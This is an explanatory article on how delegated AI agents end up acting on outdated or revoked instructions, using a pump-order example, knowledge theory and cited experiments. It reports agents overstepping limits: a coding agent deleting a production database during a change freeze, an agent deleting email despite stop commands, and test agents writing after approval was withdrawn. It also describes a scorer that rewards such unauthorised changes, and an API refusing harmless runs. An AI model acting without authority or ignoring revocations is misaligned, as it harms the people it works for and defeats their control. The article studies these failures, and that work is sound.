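# How delegated AI agents act on outdated or revised instructions when communication is delayed

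## The path of an instruction from the principal to the effect

An AI agent acts on the last instruction it received from the person it works for. Its work, such as buying goods, changing a company's software or answering mail, can continue for hours after that person has turned to something else. If the person changes the instruction in the meantime, the agent follows the old version until the change reaches it. This is often harmless, but sometimes the agent pays for, deletes or sends something when the person no longer wants it to.

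In law, a *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf another party, the agent, acts. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes the agent's authority as resting on what the principal indicates. Because "agent" now also refers to software, *delegate* is the clearer name for whoever acts for a principal. Instructions to a delegate are rarely complete. For example, someone who asks for a parcel to go out overnight without naming a carrier leaves that choice open. A later message may therefore specify a detail that the delegate has already decided for itself.

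*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer to a system of the authority to carry out a task for a user. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from only dividing a task, because delegation also transfers responsibility and authority for each part. Either party may be a human or an AI, so a delegate can pass part of its work to another agent, which can do the same. A *handover* passes a task and its requirements from one agent to the next. An agent in the middle of such a chain is a delegate to whoever instructed it and a principal to whoever it instructs. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) uses a separate word, *delegator*, for whoever assigns a task, since the whole chain may be working for someone else.

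A large language model (LLM) on its own only writes text, so it needs a surrounding program, called a *harness*, to act. Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions that draws mainly on building one such program, describes how the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, runs the tools the reply calls for, returns the results and repeats this until the work is done. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* summarizes this arrangement as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model works from its *context*, the text that the harness puts into each request, which has a size limit. When a long conversation nears the limit, the harness can replace older parts with a summary, a step known as *compaction*. A message in an inbox or a log does not influence the next action unless the harness or the agent brings it into the context.

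Much of an agent's work, such as reading a catalogue, comparing prices or drafting an order that it later discards, changes nothing outside the agent. An *effect* is a lasting change in the outside world, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, places the boundary between such work and an effect at the *commit point*, the last point where the system can still withhold the effect. A *revision*, meaning a change to what the principal wants done, can alter the outcome if the agent takes it up before the commit point. Afterwards it can only start a repair, which is not always possible. Tomašev and colleagues count financial trades, deleted databases and emails to outsiders as irreversible.

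### An order for pumps

At 09:00 a company tells its purchasing agent to order 500 pumps, and the purchasing agent passes the task to a second agent. At 09:30 the company cuts the number to 200.

| Time | Event | Purchasing agent works from | Ordering agent works from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The company asks for 500 pumps | 500 | 500, once it has the task |
| 09:30 | The company cuts the number to 200 | 500 | 500 |
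| 09:40 | The purchasing agent reads the change | 200 | 500 |
| 09:50 | The ordering agent sends the order | 200 | 500 |
| 09:55 | The ordering agent reads the change | 200 | 200 |

The supplier delivers 500 pumps, and the company pays $6,000 to return the 300 it did not want.

From 09:30 the ordering agent was working from a *stale instruction*, one that the principal had already changed. The *exposure window* is the time between the principal's change and the moment the acting delegate takes it up. Here it lasted 25 minutes, from 09:30 to 09:55. It continued after the purchasing agent read the change at 09:40 because the ordering agent was the one placing the order. The change took ten minutes to get from the company to the purchasing agent, and another fifteen to get from there to the ordering agent.

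An open window does no damage by itself. Write *r* for the time of the revision, *a* for the time the acting delegate takes it up and *c* for the commit point. The effect follows a stale instruction when *r* ≤ *c* < *a*. Had the order gone out at 09:25, the company would still have had 300 pumps too many, but delay would have had nothing to do with it. Had it gone out at 10:00, it would have been for 200. With the order at 09:50, the window needed to be shorter than 20 minutes, so the purchasing agent could have prevented the loss by getting the change to the ordering agent within ten minutes of reading it. A supplier that let buyers withdraw an order for ten minutes would have helped as well: the commit point would have moved to 10:00, five minutes after the ordering agent learned of the cut. (How likely a principal is to change an instruction in any given stretch of time is a separate matter.)

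### Instruction, permission and facts

The cut from 500 to 200 made an instruction outdated, but permission can also lapse while the instruction stays the same. Suppose the company still wants 500 pumps at 09:30, but its finance department withdraws approval for the purchase. This withdrawal of permission is called a *revocation*. Santos-Grueiro works through a case in which an agent has prepared a software deployment and the owner then revokes its only approval. The software, its destination and its specification have not changed, so a check on whether the files are current passes, and the deployment succeeds even though it violates the owner's policy. A revocation also doesn't shut the agent down. Ferreira points out that a customer may have the authority to say what an agent does on the customer's behalf, while a vendor runs the agent and has the power to shut it down.

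The facts behind an order can also change without anyone sending the agent a new message. The number of pumps and the approval may both still stand, but the reasons for the order no longer hold if the supplier doubles its price or someone finds 300 pumps in the warehouse. Santos-Grueiro uses the term "premises" for the facts on which an approval depends, and separates them from the approval because different systems often hold the two. For example, one service may grant permissions while another tracks the current version of a file.

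Outdated authority and stale evidence need to be separated because their remedies differ. In the scripted tests of *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), a live check refused all 112 operations that rested on outdated authority. Where only the evidence about a resource was stale, the system fetched fresh evidence and continued successfully in all 16 cases. The tests used local scripts, without an agent making its own payment plans, but the same reasoning applies to the pumps. An ordering agent can look up the price again, but it cannot give itself the finance department's approval.

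A single revision may also leave some permissions valid and undermine others. In *Authorization Closure Graph*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that when part of an instruction changes, only the permissions affected by that part should be cancelled. After the cut to 200, the company's approval of the supplier and the delivery address presumably still holds. After an increase to 800, however, the ordering agent could have the new number within seconds and still lack permission to spend that much.

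### Not arrived, lost, or not followed

The delivery of 500 pumps is not enough to tell what went wrong. In the example, the change to 200 had not arrived. The same order could also have gone out if the change had arrived at 09:45 and compaction had then dropped it, or if the number 200 had been in the context and the model had ordered 500 anyway. Faster messages would have helped only in the first case, where the cause was delay.

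The loss of instructions from an agent's context is well documented. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and adds "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent complies at first. Compaction then removes the condition and recasts the task as deleting promotional mail and spam, and when the user tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. No setting that the study tried kept more than 28.6% of the constraints that occurred naturally in coding work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real user sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as specifications of what to build. This suggests that "place no order until I confirm" is at much greater risk of being lost than "make it 200." The form of a reply can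 also matter. Joshi reports that a decision a person gave by clicking an option counted as a tool result rather than as typed text, and so dropped out of the summary.

An agent can also follow an old instruction after the new one has arrived. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five agent-memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. These systems keep outdated entries and mark them as invalid, but none of the five enforced the mark by default. The revoked policy ranked above its replacement and led agents to the unsafe action. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) more clearly isolates the effect of reintroducing an old rule, in a small test with seven models and five scenarios. When the models had only the dialogue, in which the user had plainly revoked or changed a rule, they followed the old rule in 1 of 35 cases. They did so in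 26 of 35 when the experimenters inserted an outdated list of the rules in force, and in none when the list was up to date.

That result comes from dialogues, so it does not show that agents at work never disregard an instruction they have. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. The agent mentioned the freeze in its own report afterwards, so the instruction had evidently arrived, though it may not have been in the agent's context when it deleted the database. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 695 incidents sorted by what the people involved could do. It codes 81 as insufficient control, 60 as a failure that someone could see but had no real chance to stop, and 42 as an attempt to intervene that did not restore control; an incident could fall into several categories.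 In one of the 42, an agent built with the OpenClaw framework kept deleting a user's email despite her repeated commands to stop. The paper's summary of the incident does not specify whether those commands waited unread or reached the model without effect. The counts cover publicly reported incidents and give no rate for agents in general, and the categories do not separate late instructions from lost or disregarded ones.

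To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the exact request from which the model produced the order. If that request contains the revised number, 200, the agent did not follow the change. If only an earlier request contains it, the agent received the change and then lost it. If no request up to that point contains it, the change had not arrived.

### Where the time goes

Part of the delay is the time a message takes to travel between machines. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system that lets agents operate their users' computers and phones, shows that this time depends on which side opens the connection. A computer in Nexus keeps a channel open and can receive a command at once. An Android phone checks for waiting commands at intervals, so a command may wait until the next check, and a phone without a connection receives nothing. The sender may receive an *acknowledgement*, a message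 confirming that the command arrived. Nexus keeps this separate from the command's result, because a device can receive a command without acting on it.

An instruction can be delayed further after it arrives, because agents commonly read new messages only at a *safe point* between actions. The coding agent Claude Code reads a steering message when the running tool calls finish, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If a tool call takes ten minutes, a message that arrives in the first second waits nearly ten minutes. Joshi lists a slower option, in which the harness holds the message until the end of the turn, which is everything the agent does before it hands control back.

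An instruction relayed through several agents can be delayed at each one. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), where language-model agents work together in simulated organisations, a message goes into the recipient's inbox and never interrupts a model reply or a tool call in progress. It is delivered by the end of the recipient's current turn at the latest. This limit applies to each message separately, so a correction to the pump order may wait for the purchasing agent and then wait again when that agent writes to the ordering agent. The correction reaches the ordering agent only if the purchasing agent passes it on.

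The company may be able to reach the ordering agent only through the purchasing agent. Tomašev and colleagues observe that the party at the start of a chain may have no arrangement with the agent at the end, and that the agent in between may not want to reveal whom it has engaged. The agent at the end is often poorly informed too. In the experimental set-up of *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), the subordinate agent sees only the instruction that its principal passes down, not the original task or the reasoning behind it. An ordering agent in that position would know to order 500 pumps but not what they were for, so it could not notice that the reason for buying so many no longer applied.

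After a principal revises an instruction, work that began under the old one keeps running. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem inside the servers that run the models. When a user revises a task, the old version may still have operations under way and finished output waiting for release, and the server has to keep both from affecting the application.

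The remaining source of delay is a principal who is slow to answer. Suppose the ordering agent had asked at 09:45 whether the company still wanted 500 pumps, and the only person who could answer was in a meeting until 10:15. Tomašev and colleagues note that humans and agents work at different speeds, so a step that needs a human adds waiting time to the whole task. The difference can be extreme. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Nexus lets an agent ask its user a question and wait for a limited time, and an expired question does not count as approval. Under that rule, an order that needed the company's consent would not have been sent at 09:50, and the company would have waited longer for its pumps.

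## What a principal and a delegate can know across a delay

When the ordering agent sent the order for 500 pumps at 09:50, it had received nothing to suggest that the company now wanted 200. It could have asked, but an answer takes time to travel and describes only what the company wanted when it replied. When communication is delayed, a delegate can therefore rarely be sure that an instruction still stands when it acts. It can estimate how likely that is, and it can sometimes be certain of a weaker claim that is good enough to act on.

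### How likely a change is

Suppose a principal revises its instructions at a constant average rate λ, so that a revision is equally likely in any minute, whatever happened before. The probability that at least one revision has occurred in the time *t* since the principal last confirmed an instruction is then

1 − e^(−λ*t*).

If the company revises its orders once every ten hours on average, λ is 0.1 per hour. By 09:50, 50 minutes had passed since the company asked for 500 pumps, so λ*t* was about 0.083 and the probability of a change was about 8%. If the company had confirmed the number at 09:45, five minutes before the order went out, the probability would have been about 0.8%. Over times this short, the probability is nearly equal to λ*t*, so an instruction a tenth as old is about a tenth as likely to have changed.

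The confirmation has to come from the company itself. If the ordering agent had asked the purchasing agent at 09:35, the purchasing agent would have replied with the 09:00 figure of 500, because it did not read the change until 09:40.

A constant rate is a doubtful assumption, because people often notice a mistake soon after they send an instruction, or come out of a meeting with several changes at once, and then change nothing overnight. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) uses the same formula for facts about the world and acknowledges that facts change in bursts. Suppose the company makes all its revisions in one hour out of every ten, at a rate of one per hour. The long-run average is still one revision every ten hours. But within the busy hour, there is a 57% chance that a 50-minute-old order has changed, and an 8% chance even if the agent checked it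 five minutes ago. During the other nine hours the risk is zero. An agent that knew only the average would be much too confident in the busy hour and needlessly careful the rest of the time.

The rate of one revision in ten hours is only an illustration. A company would have to count its own revisions to get a real figure, and it would help to record the time of day of each revision and how long it came after the previous one.

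### The freshness ceiling

An agent often decides what to do some time before it does it. Merimi and colleagues describe such a decision by six points in time. Suppose the ordering agent settled on its order at 09:20:

| Point in time | In the pump order |
|---|---|
| Someone writes the evidence | 09:00, when the company asks for 500 |
| The agent last verifies the evidence | 09:00 |
| The agent decides | 09:20 |
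| The last chance to revise the decision passes | 09:50 |
| The agent carries the decision out | 09:50 |
| Someone observes the outcome | When the pumps arrive |

The last chance to revise serves as the commit point. It can come before the action, for example when a restaurant requires an hour's notice of a cancellation.

The age of the evidence at the moment of action is the sum of two gaps. Write *f* for the gap between the last verification and the decision, here 20 minutes, and *g* for the gap between the decision and the action, here 30 minutes. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the probability that it still holds when the agent acts is

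e^(−λ(*f* + *g*)) = e^(−λ*f*) × e^(−λ*g*).

The first factor is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the agent verifies the fact at the moment it decides. The probability therefore cannot exceed e^(−λ*g*), however fresh the evidence was when the agent decided. Merimi and colleagues call this limit the *freshness ceiling*. At a rate of one revision every ten hours, the pump order had a 92.0% chance of still being right at 09:50. Perfect information at 09:20 would have raised that to 95.1%.

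Most decisions depend on more than one fact, and the rates at which those facts change add up. If the order depended on the number, the finance department's approval and the supplier's price, and each changed independently once in ten hours, the ceiling for the same 30 minutes would drop to about 86%.

The ceiling applies only to an agent that learns nothing after it has decided. The check at 09:45 lets the agent exceed it because the confirmation arrives after the agent decides but before it acts. An agent that cannot make a late check can raise the ceiling by deciding later.

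### Getting news to a decision already made

A late check works when the agent knows what to ask. Merimi and colleagues consider the harder case, in which something relevant happens and nobody connects it to the decision. In their example, a user asks an assistant at 13:05 for a restaurant for 20:30, and the assistant picks one in the Bellhaven district. At 18:40 the grid operator announces that emergency works at the Gorran substation will cut the power from 19:50. The substation supplies Bellhaven, but the operator mentions neither the restaurant nor the district.

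Whether the assistant ends up with the right choice depends on two things, which the paper calls *routing* and *judgment*. Routing gets the news to the decision before the last chance to revise it. Judgment is what the model then does with the news. The accuracy *A* of the final decisions is

*A* = (1 − π)*K* + π[ρ*S* + (1 − ρ)*L*],

where:

- π is the share of decisions that ought to change;
- *K* is how often the model keeps a decision that ought to stand;
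- ρ is how often the deciding news reaches a decision that ought to change;
- *S* is how often the model switches when that news arrives;
- *L* is how often it switches when the news does not arrive, prompted by something else.

The formula holds for any system because it only sorts decisions into cases and adds them up. It helps locate errors. If ρ is low, faster or better-aimed messages will help. If *K* is low, more messages may make things worse, because the model abandons good decisions in response to news that does not affect them.

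Merimi and colleagues propose improving routing with a *decision ledger*, a lasting record of every decision the agent has made but not yet carried out. Each entry contains the choice, its alternatives, the times, the evidence and some background facts, such as which substation supplies the district. When the model makes a decision, it also writes a few *watch conditions*, which describe events that would upset the plan and name everything the plan depends on. A search program compares each new item with the open entries and sends it to the three that match best. At the last chance to revise a decision, the model reads the items sent to that decision's entry. If there are none, the decision stands without another call to the model.

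They tested the ledger on invented decisions and invented news, so they knew exactly which items mattered. In the DIRECT test, the deciding news named the chosen option or something the evidence explicitly linked to it, such as its district. STRESS added misleading items, including notices about places with similar names and closures that would begin only after the user had left. In INDIRECT, half of the deciding notices used another name for the district or operator, or named something further back in the chain of links, such as the substation. The table gives the percentage of correct final decisions. "Perfect routing" means that the model received all the news related to its choice and nothing else.

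| Test | Model | No routing | Watch conditions | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIRECT (110 decisions) | Qwen3-8B | 45.5 | 62.7 | 82.7 |
| STRESS (75 decisions) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.0 | 93.3 | 96.0 |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 36.0 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| | Qwen3-235B | 36.0 | 86.7 | 90.7 |
| INDIRECT (128 decisions) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0 | 91.4 | 99.2 |
| | Qwen3-235B | 50.0 | 64.1 | 70.3 |
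| | Ministral 8B | 50.0 | 61.7 | 59.4 |

The watch-condition figures for INDIRECT come from keyword search. The three models scored 85.9, 57.8 and 58.6 with semantic search, which STRESS used.

The first column matches the freshness ceiling almost by construction, though Merimi and colleagues present it as confirmation. Without news, every decision stands, so accuracy equals the share of decisions that should stand, which the experimenters set when they generated the data. On a second STRESS sample with a different mix, Claude scored 61.6% without routing, compared with 36.0% on the first. The column also doesn't test the exponential formula, because the invented changes were not generated at a constant rate.

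Watch conditions helped most where the link between the news and the decision was indirect. On INDIRECT, they delivered 92% of the deciding notices, while a search that used only the text of the decision delivered 62%. Searching all the background facts delivered every deciding notice, but it also delivered 89 of the 96 notices that the experimenters had planted to mislead it, compared with 20 for watch conditions. Where the news named the option or its stated dependency, watch conditions had no advantage over simpler searches. On DIRECT, they did worse than a search for the option's name, which scored 70.0%, and on STRESS a keyword search of the decision text did about as well.

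Even with perfect routing, the weaker models made many errors. On INDIRECT, Ministral 8B made every switch it should have made but kept only 18.8% of the decisions it should have kept. With π at one half, the formula gives 0.5 × 18.8% + 0.5 × 100% = 59.4%, as in the table. Many of the errors involved timing. Ministral and Qwen3-235B abandoned every plan when they read of a disruption that would end before the plan began, while Claude kept all of those plans. When the experimenters delivered only the deciding news, every model in the STRESS and INDIRECT rows of the table got every decision right, although this also revealed that a change was due.

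The paper's claim that delivering the news is enough to make a model switch has an exception in Mistral 7B, an older model. The models in the table switched in at least 90.6% of such cases on INDIRECT. Mistral 7B switched in only 48.9% of the decisions it answered, even when it received only the deciding news. Merimi and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because it often failed to give a valid answer.

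All of this concerns news about the world, which the ledger treats as true, so applying it to revised instructions is an inference. An instruction should be easier to handle in some ways. The company's cut to 200 was addressed to the purchasing agent and plainly concerned the pump order, so the agent did not have to search for the order it affected. The failure came at the next step. A purchasing agent with a ledger could have recorded at 09:00 that it had passed the order on, to whom, and by when a change would still help. When it read the cut at 09:40, it would have known from that entry to notify the ordering agent within ten minutes. No test in the paper covers such a relay between agents.

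### What it takes to know

Even a check one minute before the commit point leaves some chance that the company has since changed its mind. The computer scientists Chandy and Misra give the underlying reason at the start of their study of how programs learn about one another. A program has access only to its own state and can find out about other programs only through messages.

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) say that an agent *knows* a fact if the fact is true in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. At 09:20 the company still wanted 500 pumps, but the ordering agent did not know this in Halpern and Moses's sense, because its records would have been identical if the company had cut the number at 09:15.

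*Silence* (Goren and Moses, 2018) relies on the principle that if something must be true whenever an agent performs an action, the agent must know that it is true. This affects how a principal should word its conditions. Suppose a company tells its ordering agent to "order 500 only if we still want 500 at that moment." If the company is free to change its mind and messages take any time at all, the agent can never know that the company still wants 500, so it can be certain of obeying only by never ordering. The company could instead require a confirmation less than five minutes old, which the agent can check from the timestamp. Or it could promise not to change the number before ten o'clock, which would give the agent certainty until then but limit the company's freedom.

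### Two generals

So far only the delegate has needed to know something, but the problem is harder when the principal and the delegate must both act and each must be sure the other will act too. The standard illustration is the *coordinated attack problem*, which Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. Neither has a plan to attack yet, and they can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

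General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn," and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, and will not attack without knowing, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and realises that A will not attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A would not know whether that message arrived.

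Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough. If no message arrives, B doesn't know the plan, so there is no joint attack. Suppose *k* delivered messages are too few but *k* + 1 are enough. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it were lost. Because the two always attack together, the other general must attack in that case too. But then *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. Since zero messages are too few, so is any larger number, and the generals never attack, even if every message arrives.

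The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses show that the generals can attack only if it is common knowledge that they are attacking, and that each delivered message adds at most one level to the series. They also prove more generally that where messages may be lost, or may take an unlimited time to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have become so without any messages. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates the first half of the argument more simply by saying that, under such conditions, it can never be common knowledge that a message has been delivered. The proofs assume that the generals follow fixed rules, whereas language models usually choose their words partly at random. However, Halpern and Moses note that their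 results extend to rules with an element of chance.

A principal and its delegate are in the generals' position when they must switch to a new instruction together or not at all. Suppose the company wants to split the order instead of cutting it. The agent is to buy 200 pumps from the usual supplier, and the company will buy the other 300 elsewhere. If only the company switches to the new plan, it ends up with 800 pumps, and if only the agent switches, the company ends up with 200. The company should therefore not buy until it knows the agent has switched, and the agent should not switch until it knows the company will buy.

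If messages between a principal and a delegate can get lost, any procedure that guarantees that both switch plans or neither does will keep both on the old plan. This is true even if they don't have to switch at the same time. Halpern and Moses show that no procedure that lets the generals in the coordinated attack problem attack can guarantee that if one does, the other eventually will. A company that insisted on this guarantee would never switch from the old plan of 500 pumps from one supplier.

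### What weaker guarantees achieve

The obvious objection is that people and computers coordinate all the time over unreliable connections. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, reply that most tasks need less than the generals do. Often it is enough for one party to act soon after the other, or to follow at some point. They add that it also depends on how finely one measures time. A father's announcement does not reach all his children in the same millisecond, but it is usually reasonable to treat it as if it did. How much coordination is possible depends mainly on what the parties can rely on about delivery:

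| What the parties can rely on | What they can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing: any message may be lost | One party acts only if the other already has |
| Every message arrives eventually | If one acts, the other eventually does |
| Every message arrives within a known time | The other acts within that time |
| The same, and both read one clock | Both act at the same moment |

The first row covers most delegated work. When the company only cuts its order to 200, it and the agent don't need to coordinate their actions. The agent needs to learn the new number before it orders, and one message can do that. If the company wants to know whether the message worked, it needs one acknowledgement. The agent won't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, but nothing it does depends on that.

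One acknowledgement also makes the split order manageable. The agent switches to 200 as soon as it reads the new plan and reports that it has switched. The company buys its 300 only after the report arrives. If the report is lost, the company will be short of pumps, but it cannot end up with 800. The shortage is temporary if the agent repeats its report until the company answers and messages eventually get through. The company can guarantee against a surplus or a shortage, but not both, so it can choose to rule out whichever would be worse.

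For this to work, the agent must acknowledge that it has replaced the old number, because a receipt would show only that the message arrived. Even then, the acknowledgement shows only what the agent knew at the time. Halpern and Moses point out that a program can forget what it once knew if its knowledge depends on its present state. If an agent confirmed the change at 09:40 and then lost it in compaction, it would order 500 pumps at 09:50, even though its confirmation was true when sent.

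The parties can also settle for a high probability of coordinating. Suppose each messenger has a one in ten chance of being captured, independently of the others. If General A sends three and then attacks, General B will hear of the plan with a probability of 99.9%. Halpern and Moses mention that such protocols exist under suitable assumptions about delivery, which here means independence. If the enemy holds the only bridge, sending more messengers doesn't help. Likewise, resending a message ten times helps little when the recipient's connection is down.

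A known maximum delay lets two parties reach common knowledge, but only if they also share a clock. Halpern and Moses imagine two robots, R2 and D2, whose messages arrive either at once or after exactly ε seconds. R2 sends a message without stating the time. After ε seconds, R2 knows that D2 has it. But D2 cannot tell how long the message took, so R2 has to wait another ε seconds before it can be sure that D2 knows that R2 knows. Each further level of knowledge takes another ε seconds, so the robots never reach common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues observe that this is true even if ε is a nanosecond. If both robots read the same clock and the message includes the time of sending, the fact that R2 sent it becomes common knowledge exactly ε seconds later.

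In practice this means setting the switch for a future time. In the pump example, the change took 25 minutes to reach the ordering agent. If the company could rely on 25 minutes as the maximum, it could write at 09:30: "Sent at 09:30. From 09:55 the new plan applies." Both would then switch at 09:55 without an acknowledgement. If their clocks might differ by up to a minute, the company would write 09:56, and the two would switch within a minute of each other. This would not have affected the order that went out at 09:50, because setting a common time makes the parties switch together but does not shorten the exposure window. The maximum also has to include the wait until the agent reads the message. An agent that reads new messages only between tool calls, and sets no time limit on those calls, has no maximum delay.

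### What silence tells a delegate

When the maximum delay is known, an agent can learn from silence. According to Goren and Moses, if the principal is certain to send a message whenever a fact ceases to hold, and its messages always arrive within a fixed time, then an agent that hears nothing knows the fact still held that long ago. For example, if the company always reports a change at once and the report always arrives within 25 minutes, an ordering agent that has heard nothing by 09:50 knows that the company still wanted 500 pumps at 09:25. This was true, since the cut came at 09:30. The agent can't rule out a revision in the last 25 minutes, but at one revision in ten hours the risk is about 4%, half of what it would be if the agent could infer nothing from silence.

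If messages can fail, an agent that hears nothing cannot tell whether its instructions are unchanged or a revision failed to arrive, but it can work out the odds. Suppose revisions occur once in ten hours on average, messages arrive instantly, and each message has an independent one-in-ten chance of being lost. The agent then misses one revision per hundred hours on average, so after 50 minutes of silence the risk that its instructions are outdated is about 0.8%. This is as good as the check at 09:45, and the agent did not have to ask. But if the connection has been down since 09:00, the silence provides no evidence and the risk is back at 8%.

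An agent can detect a broken connection if the principal sends a short "no change" message at regular intervals, because a missing message then suggests a fault. This loses the main advantage of silence, which is that the principal doesn't have to send anything. Under a lease, the agent's permission to act expires unless the principal renews it, so the agent loses its authority when the messages stop. Without a lease, an agent that stops receiving messages still has to choose between waiting and acting.

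Goren and Moses also show that if at most *f* senders can fail, and *f* + 1 are each bound to report a change, then silence from all of them proves that there was none, provided that messages always arrive in time. For the pump order, the company might have both the purchasing agent and the finance department's software tell the ordering agent of any cut. If at most one of the two can fail, silence from both means that the number stood when the reports would have been due. The finance software must learn of the cut directly from the company, however, because if it relies on the purchasing agent for the information, a single failure can silence both.

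## How agents act when a change has not reached them

An agent that hears nothing from its principal can still look for changes. Before the ordering agent buys the pumps, it can check the finance department's approval again or reread the record that holds the number. Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents do this without being reminded.

### A change after the agent has prepared

The main experiment has 18 tasks, each ending in a lasting change to data on a local service. The agent reads the current state, prepares the change and then writes it. Its instructions tell it from the start that it may write only while the owner's approval, and the conditions under which it was given, still hold. When the preparation step returns its result, the owner withdraws the approval or changes something the approval depends on. For example, the owner might cancel the agent's run, or the record that the agent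 is about to update might move to a new version.

The agent's chance of finding out depends on the condition:

- With no signal, the agent hears nothing about the change.
- With a notice, a factual message about the change arrives together with the result of the preparation.
- With a status tool, no message arrives, but the agent can query the current status at any time.

Each task ran with two different changes, which gives 36 runs per model in each condition. A program then judged every write from the logs of the owner and the service alone. It counted a write as unauthorised if the owner's records no longer permitted it when it took effect. (Whether the law would say the same of an agent that never received the revocation is a separate question.)

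The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5, Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. The table shows the number of runs, out of 36 unless otherwise stated, in which the agent completed its task through an unauthorised write.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs with the tool in which the agent queried it after the change |
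|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API refused 107 of its 288 runs across the whole experiment, under a cybersecurity category that also blocks harmless work. The API refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the answered runs are not a random sample.

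The high counts without a signal are weaker evidence of carelessness than they seem. In 22 of the 36 runs, the owner withdrew the approval itself or cancelled the run or branch, and none of the agent's tools could show this. Any agent that finished such a task finished it without authority, however careful it was. These cases are unauthorised by construction, and they mostly measure whether an agent gets its work done. In the other 14 runs the change was to a version, to the readiness of an earlier step or to the page element that the write would affect. The agent could have discovered these changes by using its ordinary read tools again. Subtracting one group from the other splits the no-signal column as follows:

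| Model | The agent's tools could show the change (14 runs) | They could not (22 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 17 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 9 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 | 13 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 | 11 | 15 |
| Fable 5 | 6 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The 14 runs are the fairer test of whether agents check again, and every model made an unauthorised completion in more than half of them.

A notice made a large difference. GPT, Sonnet and Fable between them completed only one task without authority after receiving one. The notice did not simply make them give up, since GPT still finished 11 of the 36 tasks in a way the owner permitted. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorised completions, it had sent the write in the same batch as the preparation, before the notice could arrive, so these 12 do not show disobedience. To exclude such cases, Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs that were identical up to the change and in which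 the notice came before any write. Among these pairs, unauthorised completions fell from 14 to 3 out of 22 for Qwen, from 32 to 8 out of 32 for Gemma, and to zero for the other three models. In Gemma's eight remaining cases, the agent made the write after the notice had arrived.

Sending several actions at once is a risk for stronger models too. In a separate test with LangChain, a framework for building agents, all five models put two writes to the same ticket into one message. Both writes were approved for version 7 of the ticket. Nobody else changed anything, but the first write moved the ticket to a new version, which invalidated the approval for the second. The framework carried out the second write anyway.

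With the status tool, the results depended largely on whether the agent used it. GPT queried it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. Qwen never queried it after the change, and its count stayed at 26. Sonnet queried it in a third of its runs and its count fell from 30 to 22, although with so few runs some of that drop could be chance. Querying did not always help. Of Fable's 27 answered runs, 13 had a query and 17 had an unauthorised completion, so at least three had both. In those runs, the query may have come after the write.

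GPT completed all 72 runs in which nothing changed, including the half that offered the status tool, so checking did not stop it from working. But the experiment used invented tasks, ran each one once per condition, and had the owner change something in three quarters of all runs. Its counts can therefore be used to compare conditions, but not to estimate how often agents act without authority in ordinary use.

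### Full marks for a withdrawn approval

An agent can complete a task without the authority to do so, and a test that records only completion will miss this. In one such test, τ-bench, agents serve a retailer's customers by changing its database. Santos-Grueiro took three of its tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) and kept the official scorer, but added a revocable permission to change the account. When the permission was revoked immediately before the agent's first change, the agents went ahead in 13 of 15 runs, and the scorer gave all 13 full credit. The other two runs used Qwen, which rarely completed these tasks even when the permission stayed in place.

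The agents could not have reacted to a revocation that late, so these 13 runs are not evidence against them. The runs do show a fault in the scoring, which a second set of runs makes clearer. In that set, the revocation took place when the agent first queried the status, and the reply reported it. Qwen never made a query. The other four models withheld the change in all 12 of their runs, as the rule required, but the scorer failed all 12. It compares only the final database with the expected one, so it rewarded the unauthorised changes and penalised the agents that respected the revocation. Training agents on such a score would presumably teach them not to check the status, though Santos-Grueiro did not test this.

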